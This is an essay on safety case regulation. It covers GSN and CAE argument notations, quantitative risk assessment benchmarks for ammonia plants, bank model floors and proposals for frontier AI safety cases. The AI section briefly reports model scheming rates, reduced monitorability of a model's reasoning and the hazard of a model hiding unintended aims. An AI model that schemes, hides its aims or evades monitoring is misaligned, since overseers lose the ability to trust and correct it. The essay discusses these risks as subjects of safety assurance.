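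Companies may also be able to counter confirmation bias without fixed tests. A company could have someone write a case that its system is unsafe, and then have to answer it. This might make each safety case more reliable, but it would not do much to help regulators compare them unless the people attacking each company's case were equally skilled and had equal access to information.

### Could evidence decide between the two outlooks?

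Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, suggest that whether people prefer goal-based or prescriptive rules depends on their "worldview", meaning their assumptions and expectations. They ask whether the choice between worldviews is entirely subjective or whether evidence could favour one. They reach no definite conclusion but indicate how one might look for such evidence. They also describe the benefits of goal-based regulation if its assumptions hold and the pitfalls if they don't.

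Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. Leveson and Wilkinson disagree about offshore accident rates, and Leveson herself considers it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating. She points out that Britain's good workplace safety record predates its safety cases by at least a century.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who objected to Leveson's use of the term "confirmation bias", restated her claim without it in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014). In his version, people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe under a safety case regime than when they tick off specific protective measures. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same systems, some with flaws known only to the researchers. One group would read safety cases, the other would check compliance with a standard, and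 the researchers would count how many flawed systems each group approved. Habli and colleagues note that companies are unlikely to pay for safety assurance twice, so the experiment would be difficult to run with real products.

Past accidents could provide another kind of evidence if investigators recorded whether an existing standard already covered the hazard that caused each one. If most were covered, that would suggest that the regulator should enforce its standards better. If most were new, it would be harder to argue that prescribed tests would have caught them. The construction survey that Robens relied on was a rough attempt at this, but most of the accidents in it came from everyday hazards, so it gives little support to either side in the argument over major disasters.

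## The case for a fixed structure with free choice of methods

Under the fixed-structure view, the regulator sets the form of a safety case's claim and lists the points every company must justify, while each company decides how to justify them. A camp with a rope swing, for example, could choose between a sandbag trial and an engineer's calculation. Either way, it would have to state which children may use the swing, which injuries it considered and how sure it is of the result.

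Two supporters of free choice, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, later worked on a structure of this kind. They had co-written the paper on air traffic rules with Penny and Eaton, and about a decade later they joined HARMONICS, a European project on safety software for nuclear plants. In *Safety Justification Frameworks* (2012), they and their colleagues complained that countries justified such software by different principles and methods, which hindered cooperation, kept companies from sharing costs and made licensing less predictable. They wanted to produce a common template for justifying the systems that protect reactors.

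Regimes differ in how much they fix. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, lists topics that a safety case must cover, while European rail rules also limit companies to three methods of showing that a risk is acceptable.

### Which parts to fix

A regulator could require the following nine elements in every safety case.

| Element | What the company states | What the regulator can do with it |
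|---|---|---|
| System and setting | The version of the system, where it operates and who uses it | See whether two claims concern similar uses, and notice when a change has made the evidence out of date |
| Hazards covered | The hazards the case deals with, and any it leaves out | Spot a hazard that one company found and another missed |
| Harm measured | What counts as one harmful event, and the unit (per mile, per year, per user) | Put two figures on the same scale |
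| Threshold | The most harm the company considers acceptable, and why | Hold every case to one bar |
| Confidence | How sure the company is, and how it worked that out | Discount a good result that comes from very little data |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to hold | Test the assumptions, and know when the case has lapsed |
| Known counter-evidence | Failed tests, incidents and objections from staff | See what the company had to explain away |
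| Independent check | Who checked the case, what they had access to and who paid them | Decide how much checking is left to do |
| Data after release | What the company will record, and which results would make it withdraw the claim | Compare the company's predictions with what happens |

Whether two claims can be compared depends mostly on the setting, the hazards, the harm and the level of confidence. The entries on assumptions, counter-evidence and independent checks mainly help an outsider audit a single claim. The counter-evidence entry also partly addresses Leveson's worry that companies select evidence that favours them. A company could still leave it almost blank, so the regulator would sometimes need to check it against the company's test records and incident logs.

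For each element of a safety case, the regulator can require developers to answer a question in their own way, or it can set the answer too. Under the first approach, Google DeepMind would have had to define "severe harm" in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a rival could have chosen a different definition. To rank developers, a regulator has to set the definition of harm, the unit and the level of confidence. It has much less reason to set the assumptions, because they depend on the system and the developer's chosen method.

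### Two driverless car firms on the same form

Suppose two firms run driverless cars. Firm A reports 8 injury crashes in 10 million miles, or 0.8 per million. Firm B reports none in 1 million miles, so it can advertise a perfect record.

The regulator's form also requires both firms to state an upper bound, the highest crash rate reasonably consistent with their data, at 95% confidence. For B, the bound is about 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of driving a million miles without one. For A, it is about 1.4, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of 8 or fewer crashes in 10 million miles. Both figures assume that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. A can therefore support a stronger safety claim than B, even though B's observed crash rate is lower.

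B's cars may well be safer than A's, but they have not driven far enough to show it. Even if B's cars crashed at A's recorded rate, B would have had a 45% chance of recording no crashes.

The entry for confidence shows this difference, and the regulator's threshold determines whether each firm passes. If the regulator required firms to show a rate below 2 per million, A would pass, but B would have to wait until it had driven about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash.

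Data collected after release can also raise a firm's reported crash rate while strengthening its safety claim. Suppose B has one injury crash in its second million miles. Its reported rate rises from zero to 0.5 per million, but the upper bound on its rate falls from 3.0 to about 2.4. A regulator that looked only at the reported rate would think B's case had weakened.

The firms might also define harm differently. If A counts every bruise and B counts only injuries that need hospital treatment, the entry for harm will show the difference, and A can recount from its records. If only 2 of A's 8 crashes sent anyone to hospital, A's upper bound under B's definition is about 0.6.

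Differences in road type are harder to deal with. Suppose B drove only on motorways and A drove mostly in cities. The entry for setting would show this, but A could not convert its city miles into motorway miles. It could only report its motorway driving separately. If A had driven 1 million motorway miles with one injury crash, its upper bound on motorways would be about 4.7 injury crashes per million miles, and B would now have the stronger claim. This comparison is fairer, but it uses only a tenth of A's data. If A had never driven on a motorway, the regulator could hold each firm to a threshold for its own kind of road, but could not say which firm was safer.

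### Goal Structuring Notation

A completed form shows what a company claims, but a reviewer also has to see why the evidence supports the claim. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for showing this. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote in *Safety Case Development* that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference the industrial safety cases they studied to "pull out" the argument. The argument often turned out to be convincing once they had found it. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) says that free text also makes it hard to ensure that everyone involved understands the argument in the same way.

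*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* illustrates GSN with a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The writer starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. GSN calls a claim a goal, and this one goes in a rectangle at the top of the page. The writer then attaches context to define the claim's terms. "The pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Adequately safe" means that the company has reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. "Routine use" means following the user's guide to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines.

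The writer then chooses a strategy, which explains how smaller claims will support the main one. Here the strategy is to address each credible hazard in turn, and another context element refers to the log where the company lists those hazards. The writer then adds three new goals, each stating that the company has adequately addressed one risk: low blood sugar, high blood sugar or infection. The writer breaks down each goal in the same way until evidence can support the resulting claims directly. One branch under low blood sugar, for example, might end in a circle that refers to a bench test in which the pump never exceeded the programmed dose.

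If a goal has no support yet, the writer marks it with a diamond, meaning "undeveloped", so the diagram also shows what is missing. In a GSN version of the Nimrod safety case, a diamond should have marked every hazard that BAE left open.

A small square on a line of the diagram, called an assurance claim point, refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that step. For the bench test, that argument might cover who ran the test and how they calibrated the equipment, like the "backing" evidence in the draft air traffic rules. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* recommends keeping this material out of the main argument, because mixing the two produces long, rambling cases in which readers lose track of how the company controls the hazards.

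Basic GSN has symbols for assumptions and justifications but none for evidence against a claim, although researchers have proposed extensions. A regulator that adopted it would therefore need a separate entry for counter-evidence.

### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Adelard developed a similar notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A claim states that the system has some property, evidence supports the claim, and an argument explains why that evidence is enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones, but every branch should end in evidence.

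Bishop and colleagues give the example of a computer that must guarantee a condition in a nuclear plant, such as keeping a temperature below a limit. They divide the claim that it does so into two smaller claims. The first is that the specification is adequate, so a computer that follows it will guarantee the condition. The second is that the software follows the specification correctly.

Once someone has written that argument down, a reader can check whether the two smaller claims are enough. They are not, because the computer's hardware could fail. Bishop and colleagues left hardware out on purpose to keep the example short, but a reviewer could find an accidental gap in the same way.

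The structure also allows different methods. To show that the specification is adequate, a company could cite compliance with a standard, test the specification on a model of the plant, or look for unsafe behaviour that it would permit. Bishop and colleagues want companies to combine all three. A standard may not cover the condition that the computer has to guarantee, so compliance alone cannot support the claim. The claim that the software follows the specification is divided into smaller claims, including that the program running in the plant matches the source code the engineers checked.

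### Do these notations help reviewers?

Many safety engineers use GSN. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. But its popularity does not show that it helps anyone find mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues expected that a fixed structure would let an assessor who doubted one piece of evidence see which claims depended on it, and would give the assessor a better chance of noticing a flawed argument. They thought the larger benefit might be that developers would find the flaw first. These predictions are plausible, and the paper illustrates them with an example from the car industry.

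Habli and colleagues later found very little evidence to test such predictions. Researchers had extended the notations, built software for them and translated safety arguments into formal logic, but the main study of whether safety cases work relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues also found little sign that companies reused argument patterns, which are ready-made structures for common safety claims. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a whole industry will adopt one template, though they mainly attribute the lack of evidence for reuse to the small number of people who publish their experiences.

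They suspect that the benefit depends on the system. A clearer argument might make almost no difference to the safety of ordinary braking software in a piloted airliner, but might reduce accidents with an unmanned aircraft that steers itself around an airport. Even then, too much mathematical formality could make the argument harder to discuss and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise. They offer these as hypotheses and propose following airborne software for five years to see whether projects with GSN safety cases have fewer software-related safety events than projects that use only a hazard log or standard certification documents.

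There is a little evidence on how consistently people judge arguments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski. Thirty-one master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale, and later rated the same steps again. Their second ratings typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. One point is the difference between "high" and "very high" confidence in a conclusion.

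These figures compare each student's ratings only with that student's own earlier ones, so two different reviewers might disagree by more. Experienced assessors, however, might be more consistent than students. But if a five-point scale runs from rejection to full acceptance, a one-point difference could decide whether a company gets its licence.

Reviewers may disagree for reasons that no diagram shows. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* (Mayo, Weaver and Kelly, 2006) points out that an assessor's confidence also depends on how novel the argument is, how experienced the people involved are and how large the system is. Assessors often leave these factors unstated. A regulator could ask its assessors to write them down, which would at least show why two of them reached different verdicts on similar cases.

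Researchers could test the notations in much the same way as Ladkin's claim about wrong approvals, by giving some reviewers a flawed safety case in prose and others the same case in GSN.

### Putting a number on confidence

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves, a number that would make cases easy to compare. In most of these techniques, an analyst rates each piece of evidence and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. For nine of the twelve, they found an example in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They could not test the other three this way, because two came without a worked example that they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable.

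One of their examples has 21 hazards, all with fairly good evidence, and the top claim scores 0.80 out of 1. They then supposed that the evidence for one hazard had turned out to be very weak, and cut its rating from 0.80 to 0.05. Because the evidence for the other 20 hazards was good, the overall score fell only to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique.

Merging nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.08, and the technique then rejected the argument. A company that had to report this score could therefore raise it almost tenfold by splitting one hazard into nineteen.

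Another technique's result was barely affected by whether the company had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the analyst's confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

The inventors of one technique surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, while none disagreed. Graydon and Holloway give this little weight, because people in surveys tend to support what they think the researchers hope to find, and the experts had no data on how well the technique worked.

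A more modest use of numbers may be safer. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* describes software that estimates doubt only for arguments that assessors have already judged sound. The estimates help assessors find weak points and compare arguments, but do not determine the overall decision. In the simplest version, the doubt about the top claim is the sum of the doubts about all the evidence, so one very doubtful item is not hidden by averaging.

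On this evidence, the form of the confidence entry should depend on the claim. The upper bounds for firms A and B came from counts of crashes and miles, and anyone with those counts can check them. If a claim rests on a chain of reasoning, the company can tell the regulator more by describing its main doubts than by calculating a percentage.

### Proposals for frontier AI

AI developers make many choices that look technical but depend on what they consider acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes that the EU's AI regulator keep a public list of the points where developers must make such choices. Developers would place their decisions on the list and explain the principles behind them, but could decide as they liked.

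One of Martino Lena's examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its safety tests. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test does not show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss one. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but notes that the card does not mark it as more than a technical choice.

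The way a developer counts refusals can change a result a lot. Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures and 29% if the developer leaves them out. With a capability threshold of 40%, only the first way of counting would trigger stronger safeguards. A regulator comparing two developers' scores would need to know how each had counted refusals.

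OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Martino Lena argues that better science would not settle whether this was acceptable, because someone still has to decide what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation.

The list of choices could follow the stages of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires some justifications but lets developers decide how much to explain. The regulator could draw up a first version from public documents. It could then see which choices most developers share, which developers consistently differ from the rest, and why. A developer could still make an important choice that nobody had thought to include, so the regulator would have to keep adding to the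 list.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* focuses more on the work done before a model is ready for release. It criticises existing outlines of AI safety cases for relying too much on tests of the finished model. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a few test flights without a crash would not be enough to prove it safe. The paper argues that AI developers should identify hazards early, remove or reduce them, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it. For example, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone at OpenAI would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

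The paper illustrates its approach with a GSN diagram. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. The next level covers two hazards: that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it could hide aims its developers did not intend. The argument for each hazard has branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A safety case based only on tests of the finished model would leave the development branch empty, so a reviewer could spot the omission immediately.

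The diagram cites published research on various safety methods as its evidence, so it shows the form of an argument without arguing that any particular model is safe. It also does not define what counts as catastrophic. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and raises the questions of whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide.

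The paper argues against turning safety case arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case has to change along with the system. But it says industry standards for particular hazards would be useful, like those carmakers use to decide how rigorously to treat a risk. A regulator could accommodate both points by standardising the hazards and the rigour each requires, while letting developers choose their own arguments.

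Martino Lena's list of developers' choices and the GSN diagram of their reasoning would make AI safety cases easier to audit. But a regulator who wanted to rank two models would still have to define the harm and how to measure it.

### Filling in the form

The main objection to a fixed structure is that companies will learn to fill in the form without thinking about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns about "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. Kelly's concern that safety cases in the same field start to look alike is even stronger if the regulator requires them to share a structure.

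Graydon and Holloway give an example of how this could happen. One technique they examined uses four questions to determine how far to trust a company's hazard log. Did someone other than its author verify it? Can the assessor identify the manager responsible, to confirm that independence? Are there records of who attended the hazard workshops? Is there information on the staff's competence? Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who work independently, attend the training and have a well-documented history of incompetence. The answer to every question is yes, so the technique assigns the log very high confidence.

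One reply is that these are bad questions, because a company can answer them by showing that a document exists. A regulator could instead ask which hazards the verifier found that the author had missed. An incompetent author and verifier would find this question much harder to answer convincingly, and a competent reviewer could check their answer.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that good practice depends more on how people write a safety case than on new notations or tools. It recommends that writers look for ways each level of the argument could be wrong before going on to the next. After claiming that the insulin pump's design addresses the risk of low blood sugar, for instance, they might ask what happens if a tired patient enters the same dose twice. They would then change the design or the argument, or explain why neither needs to change. Independent reviewers would examine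 the case at several points during development, and the company would update it when the pump or its use changed.

Bishop and colleagues also think that confidence comes from review and challenge. They would no more believe an unreviewed safety case than a scientific result without peer review. A fixed structure can save reviewers time they would otherwise spend looking for the argument, but it cannot supply the challenge.

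A regulator could also end its form with an open question about what else could make the system dangerous. If several companies named the same hazard, the regulator could add it to the list that every company has to address.

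## How far independent analysts differ on the same plant

Giving several teams the same system to assess and comparing their answers can show how much the choice of method matters. Researchers have done this with chemical plants, using quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which offshore operators also rely on. A QRA produces a number, so anyone can see how far two teams disagree.

### How analysts build a QRA

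Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) describe four steps in *ASSURANCE*. The analysts find the parts of the plant that matter for safety, work out how an accident could develop in each, calculate how often each accident would happen and how much harm it would do, and combine the results.

Suppose a house stands near a tank of liquid ammonia, which turns into a poisonous gas when it escapes. An analyst identifies two accident scenarios. The tank would burst about once in a million years, and the cloud would kill 30% of the people standing outside the house. The hose that fills the tank would come loose about once in 10,000 years, and its smaller cloud would kill 3%. The wind blows towards the house one-sixth of the time.

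For someone who stands outside the house all year, the burst tank adds 0.05 in a million to the yearly risk of death (one in a million, times one-sixth, times 30%). The hose adds 0.5 in a million. The total, 0.55 in a million, is the individual risk at that spot. Analysts draw a line on the map through places with the same individual risk, and planners can forbid houses inside it. Analysts may also calculate societal risk, which is how often an accident would kill at least a given number of people.

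In the Netherlands, planners may not allow houses where the individual risk is above one in a million per year, so this house would pass. But a second analyst who thinks the hose comes loose three times as often would get 1.55 in a million, and the house would fail. A third analyst who overlooks the hose would get 0.05 in a million. Analysts also have to choose how long staff would take to close a valve, how much of the liquid would evaporate and what dose would kill. Markert and colleagues quote a remark that risk analysis is "more an art than an exact scientific discipline".

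### The first European benchmark

Between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams from several European countries analysed the same ammonia plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work, which aimed partly to separate the effect of the analyst from the effect of the method. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, one team was to use the program SAFETI twice, once quickly with its default settings and once in detail, and the Dutch housing ministry was to do the quick version independently.

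The teams' final results differed greatly. Pasman and Fabiano's *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* calls this spread an "Achilles heel" of risk analysis. The organisers could not explain the spread in enough detail. If one team's risk figure is a hundred times another's, the first team may have assumed more frequent accidents, larger clouds or a more poisonous gas, and some of its other assumptions may have lowered the figure. A regulator who knows only the two totals can't tell which assumption to standardise.

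### ASSURANCE: seven teams and one ammonia store

A second project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and compared the work of seven teams at each step of their analysis. The teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research institute TNO and the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They analysed a real ammonia store with a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks holding 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The organisers disguised the site by inventing its surroundings, with more people nearby than really lived there.

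*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of seven teams, which each analysed scenarios of their own choosing and eleven common ones. Six teams estimated how often these accidents would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong first.

In the first round, the highest estimate for one 10-inch pipe was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap arose because the teams interpreted the task differently. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. For another pipe, one team counted the risk of a break along 10 metres and another along 1,000 metres. The organisers therefore set common pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate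 divided by the lowest.

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The common assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes but much less of the disagreement about unloading arms. Estimates for the truck's tank differed more afterward, because one team's new estimate was about 600 times its old one.

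Five teams estimated that the truck's unloading arm would fail less than once in 100,000 years, while the sixth estimated about once in 480 years. The sixth team considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move by accident, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but a regulator who discarded it would also lose an explicit estimate of how often a driver pulls away with the arm still attached.

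### Distances and planning decisions

The teams also disagreed about how far a dangerous cloud would travel. One measure was the distance at which the ammonia would kill 1% of people within half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank in calm weather, their estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Scientists did not understand this accident well, and the teams predicted that anywhere from 8% to 60% of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water.

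For the refrigerated tank, the teams' answers ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres, mainly because they defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank would vanish and release everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid. One team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail.

These differences would have affected planning decisions. Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. The average distance from the plant to the line marking a risk of one in a million per year ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest area was about four times the smallest. A house 1,000 metres away would have been inside the line on three of the maps and outside it on two. For the higher risk of one in 100,000, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, and the largest area was about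 110 times the smallest.

The teams' societal risk figures differed too. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the number of people affected by a single accident ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion would have allowed 10, so every team that calculated societal risk found the plant unacceptable. A regulator who only wanted to check the plant against that criterion could have relied on any of them. But the plant failed by a wide margin because the organisers had invented a dense population around it. The choice of team can matter when a case is closer to the limit, as the house at 1,000 metres shows.

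Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. A regulator who sees only one analysis and its error range will therefore tend to underestimate the uncertainty.

### Agreement on which accidents were likeliest

The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed more on which accidents were most likely than on how often they would happen. After the second round, all six considered a failure of the ship's unloading arm the most likely of the common accidents, although their estimates ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. Four of the six considered a rupture of the truck's tank the least likely. A plant manager can use such agreement to decide what to fix first, but a regulator could not use it to judge which of two plants was safer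 if a different team had analysed each one.

The seventh team's method ranked the accidents in a very different order. It placed rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely, because only one or two things had to go wrong first. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting the barriers to an accident is of little use unless someone also judges how good each barrier is. For example, one very reliable valve may protect better than three poor ones.

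### Why the teams disagreed

Most of the causes of disagreement that ASSURANCE identified were choices by the analysts. Teams used different databases of equipment failures, and sometimes took different figures from the same database. They disagreed about which causes of failure to include and whether to adjust for corrosion or vibration. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, as distinct from gaps in scientific knowledge. They rated each factor's importance with stars, and only the definition of the scenario received five. The flow of ammonia from a short broken pipe, which is well-understood physics, received one. Hourtolou's report for the French participant INERIS, *ASSURANCE* (2002), also concludes that expert judgement was the largest source of variation.

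Some of the disagreement came from the design of the exercise. The teams visited the plant only once and had to send their questions to its staff through the organisers. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues think the resulting misunderstandings may have had an unusually large influence. A consultant working for the plant's owner could have settled a question about a pipe by measuring it. On the other hand, the participants were established research bodies, regulators and consultancies, and less experienced analysts might have differed more.

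### The Dutch benchmark and the coloured books

If analysts' choices cause most of the disagreement, written guidelines should reduce it. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) describes a benchmark that gives some evidence on this, organised by the Dutch public health institute RIVM. Participants used five sets of tools available in the Netherlands to analyse an imaginary plant with a mixture of flammable and toxic substances. The organisers asked them to follow the "coloured books", a series of Dutch guidelines on risk analysis.

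Every participant departed from the books somewhere, because their software could not follow the prescribed method, they found a step impractical, or they disagreed with the method on principle. Their results were still largely within a factor of ten of one another, which Ale and colleagues considered a tremendous improvement on earlier benchmarks. The participants agreed well on accidents that the books covered, but less well where the books offered no established method.

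The comparison with ASSURANCE does not isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the plants were different and analysts working in one country may share unwritten habits. But the pattern within the Dutch results suggests that the guidelines helped.

Ale and colleagues also warned that the authorities were unlikely to detect departures from the books, or to insist consistently that consultants follow them. A regulator who believed that every QRA followed the same guidelines would therefore have overestimated how comparable the figures were. Ale and colleagues thought the spread would be hard to reduce much further unless the law made the books compulsory.

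### What the Netherlands gained by prescribing one method

The Dutch government went further and prescribed the software too. It chose SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of SAFETI, in 2006 and wrote it into law in 2008, together with a manual that fixes the scenarios and failure frequencies. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the first five years. The reviewers were partly judging their own institute's work, because they work at RIVM, which maintains the method.

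They found that calculations had become much more uniform and that companies and authorities argued less about them. Companies now had to submit their input files, which inspectors with the same software could rerun. Inspectors sometimes found that the data in a file did not match the written report, often because of copying errors. These mismatches would have been much harder to notice under the old system.

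The common software also attracted people with little experience. A company could get a licence by sending one employee on a four-day course, and by 2010 about 190 organisations had one, including some authorities that wanted to check other people's work. Together they carried out only about 250 QRAs a year, so most had little practice, and the quality varied a lot. Flanders, by comparison, had 23 recognised experts in 12 companies. Analysts still had to understand the plant even though the calculation was prescribed, and the Dutch authorities planned to have a smaller group of experts approve the results.

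### What it lost

More seriously, every analyst can now get the same wrong answer. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) examines in detail one accident, the explosion of a road tanker delivering liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) to a filling station. It traces the Dutch failure frequency for pressure vessels to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. Around the end of the 1970s, analysts cut the figure by a factor of at least ten without explaining why. For fixed installations, British authorities used an explosion frequency 40 to 140 times higher than the Dutch one.

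The result is sensitive to the assumed likelihood of an explosion. For a filling station of average size with uninsulated tankers, the prescribed method puts the one-in-a-million line 50 metres from the filling point. The line would move to 100 metres if an explosion were 50% more likely, and to 190 metres if it were ten times as likely. Van Xanten and colleagues call the method's consistency "artificially high" because it comes from forbidding analysts to change the inputs. The method does not always err in the same direction, though, as its formula for deaths from heat is more pessimistic than two alternatives they tried.

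They also found that an incorrect assumption about when escaping gas ignites was knowingly kept in the manual so that results would stay close to earlier calculations. This makes it easier to track risk over time, but the lines on the map show less about the real danger.

A company that makes its plant safer may get no credit for it. Because the manual fixes the failure frequencies, better training or maintenance barely affects the result. Uijt de Haag and colleagues agree that this is a drawback. The law lets companies propose a better model, but they must validate it and make it available to competitors. Only two companies had asked to do so in five years. RIVM dismissed one request immediately for lack of information and found the other acceptable provided the company shared its model.

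Pasman and Fabiano call requiring a single program "scientifically unsatisfactory" and fear that it will discourage improvements. Pasman also co-wrote the filling station study, so the two criticisms are not independent. But RIVM's own authors accept much of the criticism, including that the data are old. They and the critics mainly disagree about whether uniform results justify the method despite its weaknesses. They may do so for a planner who must treat two landowners equally, but a company deciding which safety measure to buy needs a different analysis.

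### Later tests with hydrogen and ammonia

Analysts have more to disagree about with newer technologies. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes an EU-funded project in which nine partners from seven countries studied an imaginary hydrogen filling station. At first the partners could use their usual methods. Their results took so many forms that the organisers could hardly compare them and added a second stage, in which six partners analysed four closely specified leaks.

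One case was an 8-millimetre leak inside the compressor building. The partners' estimates of how fast the hydrogen escaped were within a factor of two, but their estimates of explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The lowest was based on walls that would give way early and release the pressure, and the highest on strong walls. Both could have been correct for the building each partner had in mind.

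Two groups also used a risk matrix, a grid that combines how likely an accident is with how severe it would be. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, even after allowing for alarms and emergency shutdowns. The Norwegian company GexCon placed all of its scenarios in the green zone, which meant the station needed no further safety measures. The groups divided the axes differently, so "red" and "green" did not mean the same thing on both grids.

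None of these exercises could show which team was right, because there was no actual accident at the plant to check the predictions against. Gant (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, compares 21 teams' computer predictions of ammonia concentrations with measurements from experimental field releases in the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, the predictions spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Most models still did acceptably well when their users gave them suitable inputs, and no type of model was clearly the best.

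Even teams using the same model usually got different answers. The organisers' web page, ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, lists five organisations that used the program PHAST, in three versions. A regulator who prescribes software but not its version and settings should therefore still expect some disagreement. If methods can be tested against measurements, the regulator can instead accept any method that predicts the measurements well enough.

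### Banks and their own risk models

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a bank that estimates less risk needs less capital to absorb losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets these rules, published a test in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, companies and other banks.

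The pattern was like the one in ASSURANCE. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank reporting capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the differences could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although most banks were within one point. Unlike the chemical analysts, the banks had money at stake, since a lower risk estimate let them lend more with the same capital.

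In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor rather than a single model for every bank. A bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard methods give. Suppose the standard methods give €100 billion for each of two banks, and their own models give €60 billion and €90 billion. The first bank has to use €72.5 billion, while the second can keep its own figure. The floor narrows the gap from €30 billion to €17.5 billion and limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model.

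A safety regulator could similarly let companies use their own QRA but limit how far the result could fall below that of a standard method. A Dutch company would then get some credit for better maintenance. But the limit would offer little protection if the standard method badly underestimated the risk.

### From numbers to arguments

Many safety cases, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, rest on an argument instead of a calculated risk. Arguments that give no frequency can't differ by a factor of 14,000, as ASSURANCE's failure frequencies did, but analysts can still define the terms in them differently. Reviewers of the Gemini case had to supply their own meaning for "severe harm", much as the ASSURANCE teams had for "catastrophic rupture". When QRA teams report distances of 250 metres and 5 kilometres, the gap at least prompts somebody to ask what each team meant, whereas two written arguments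 can appear to agree while using the same word differently.

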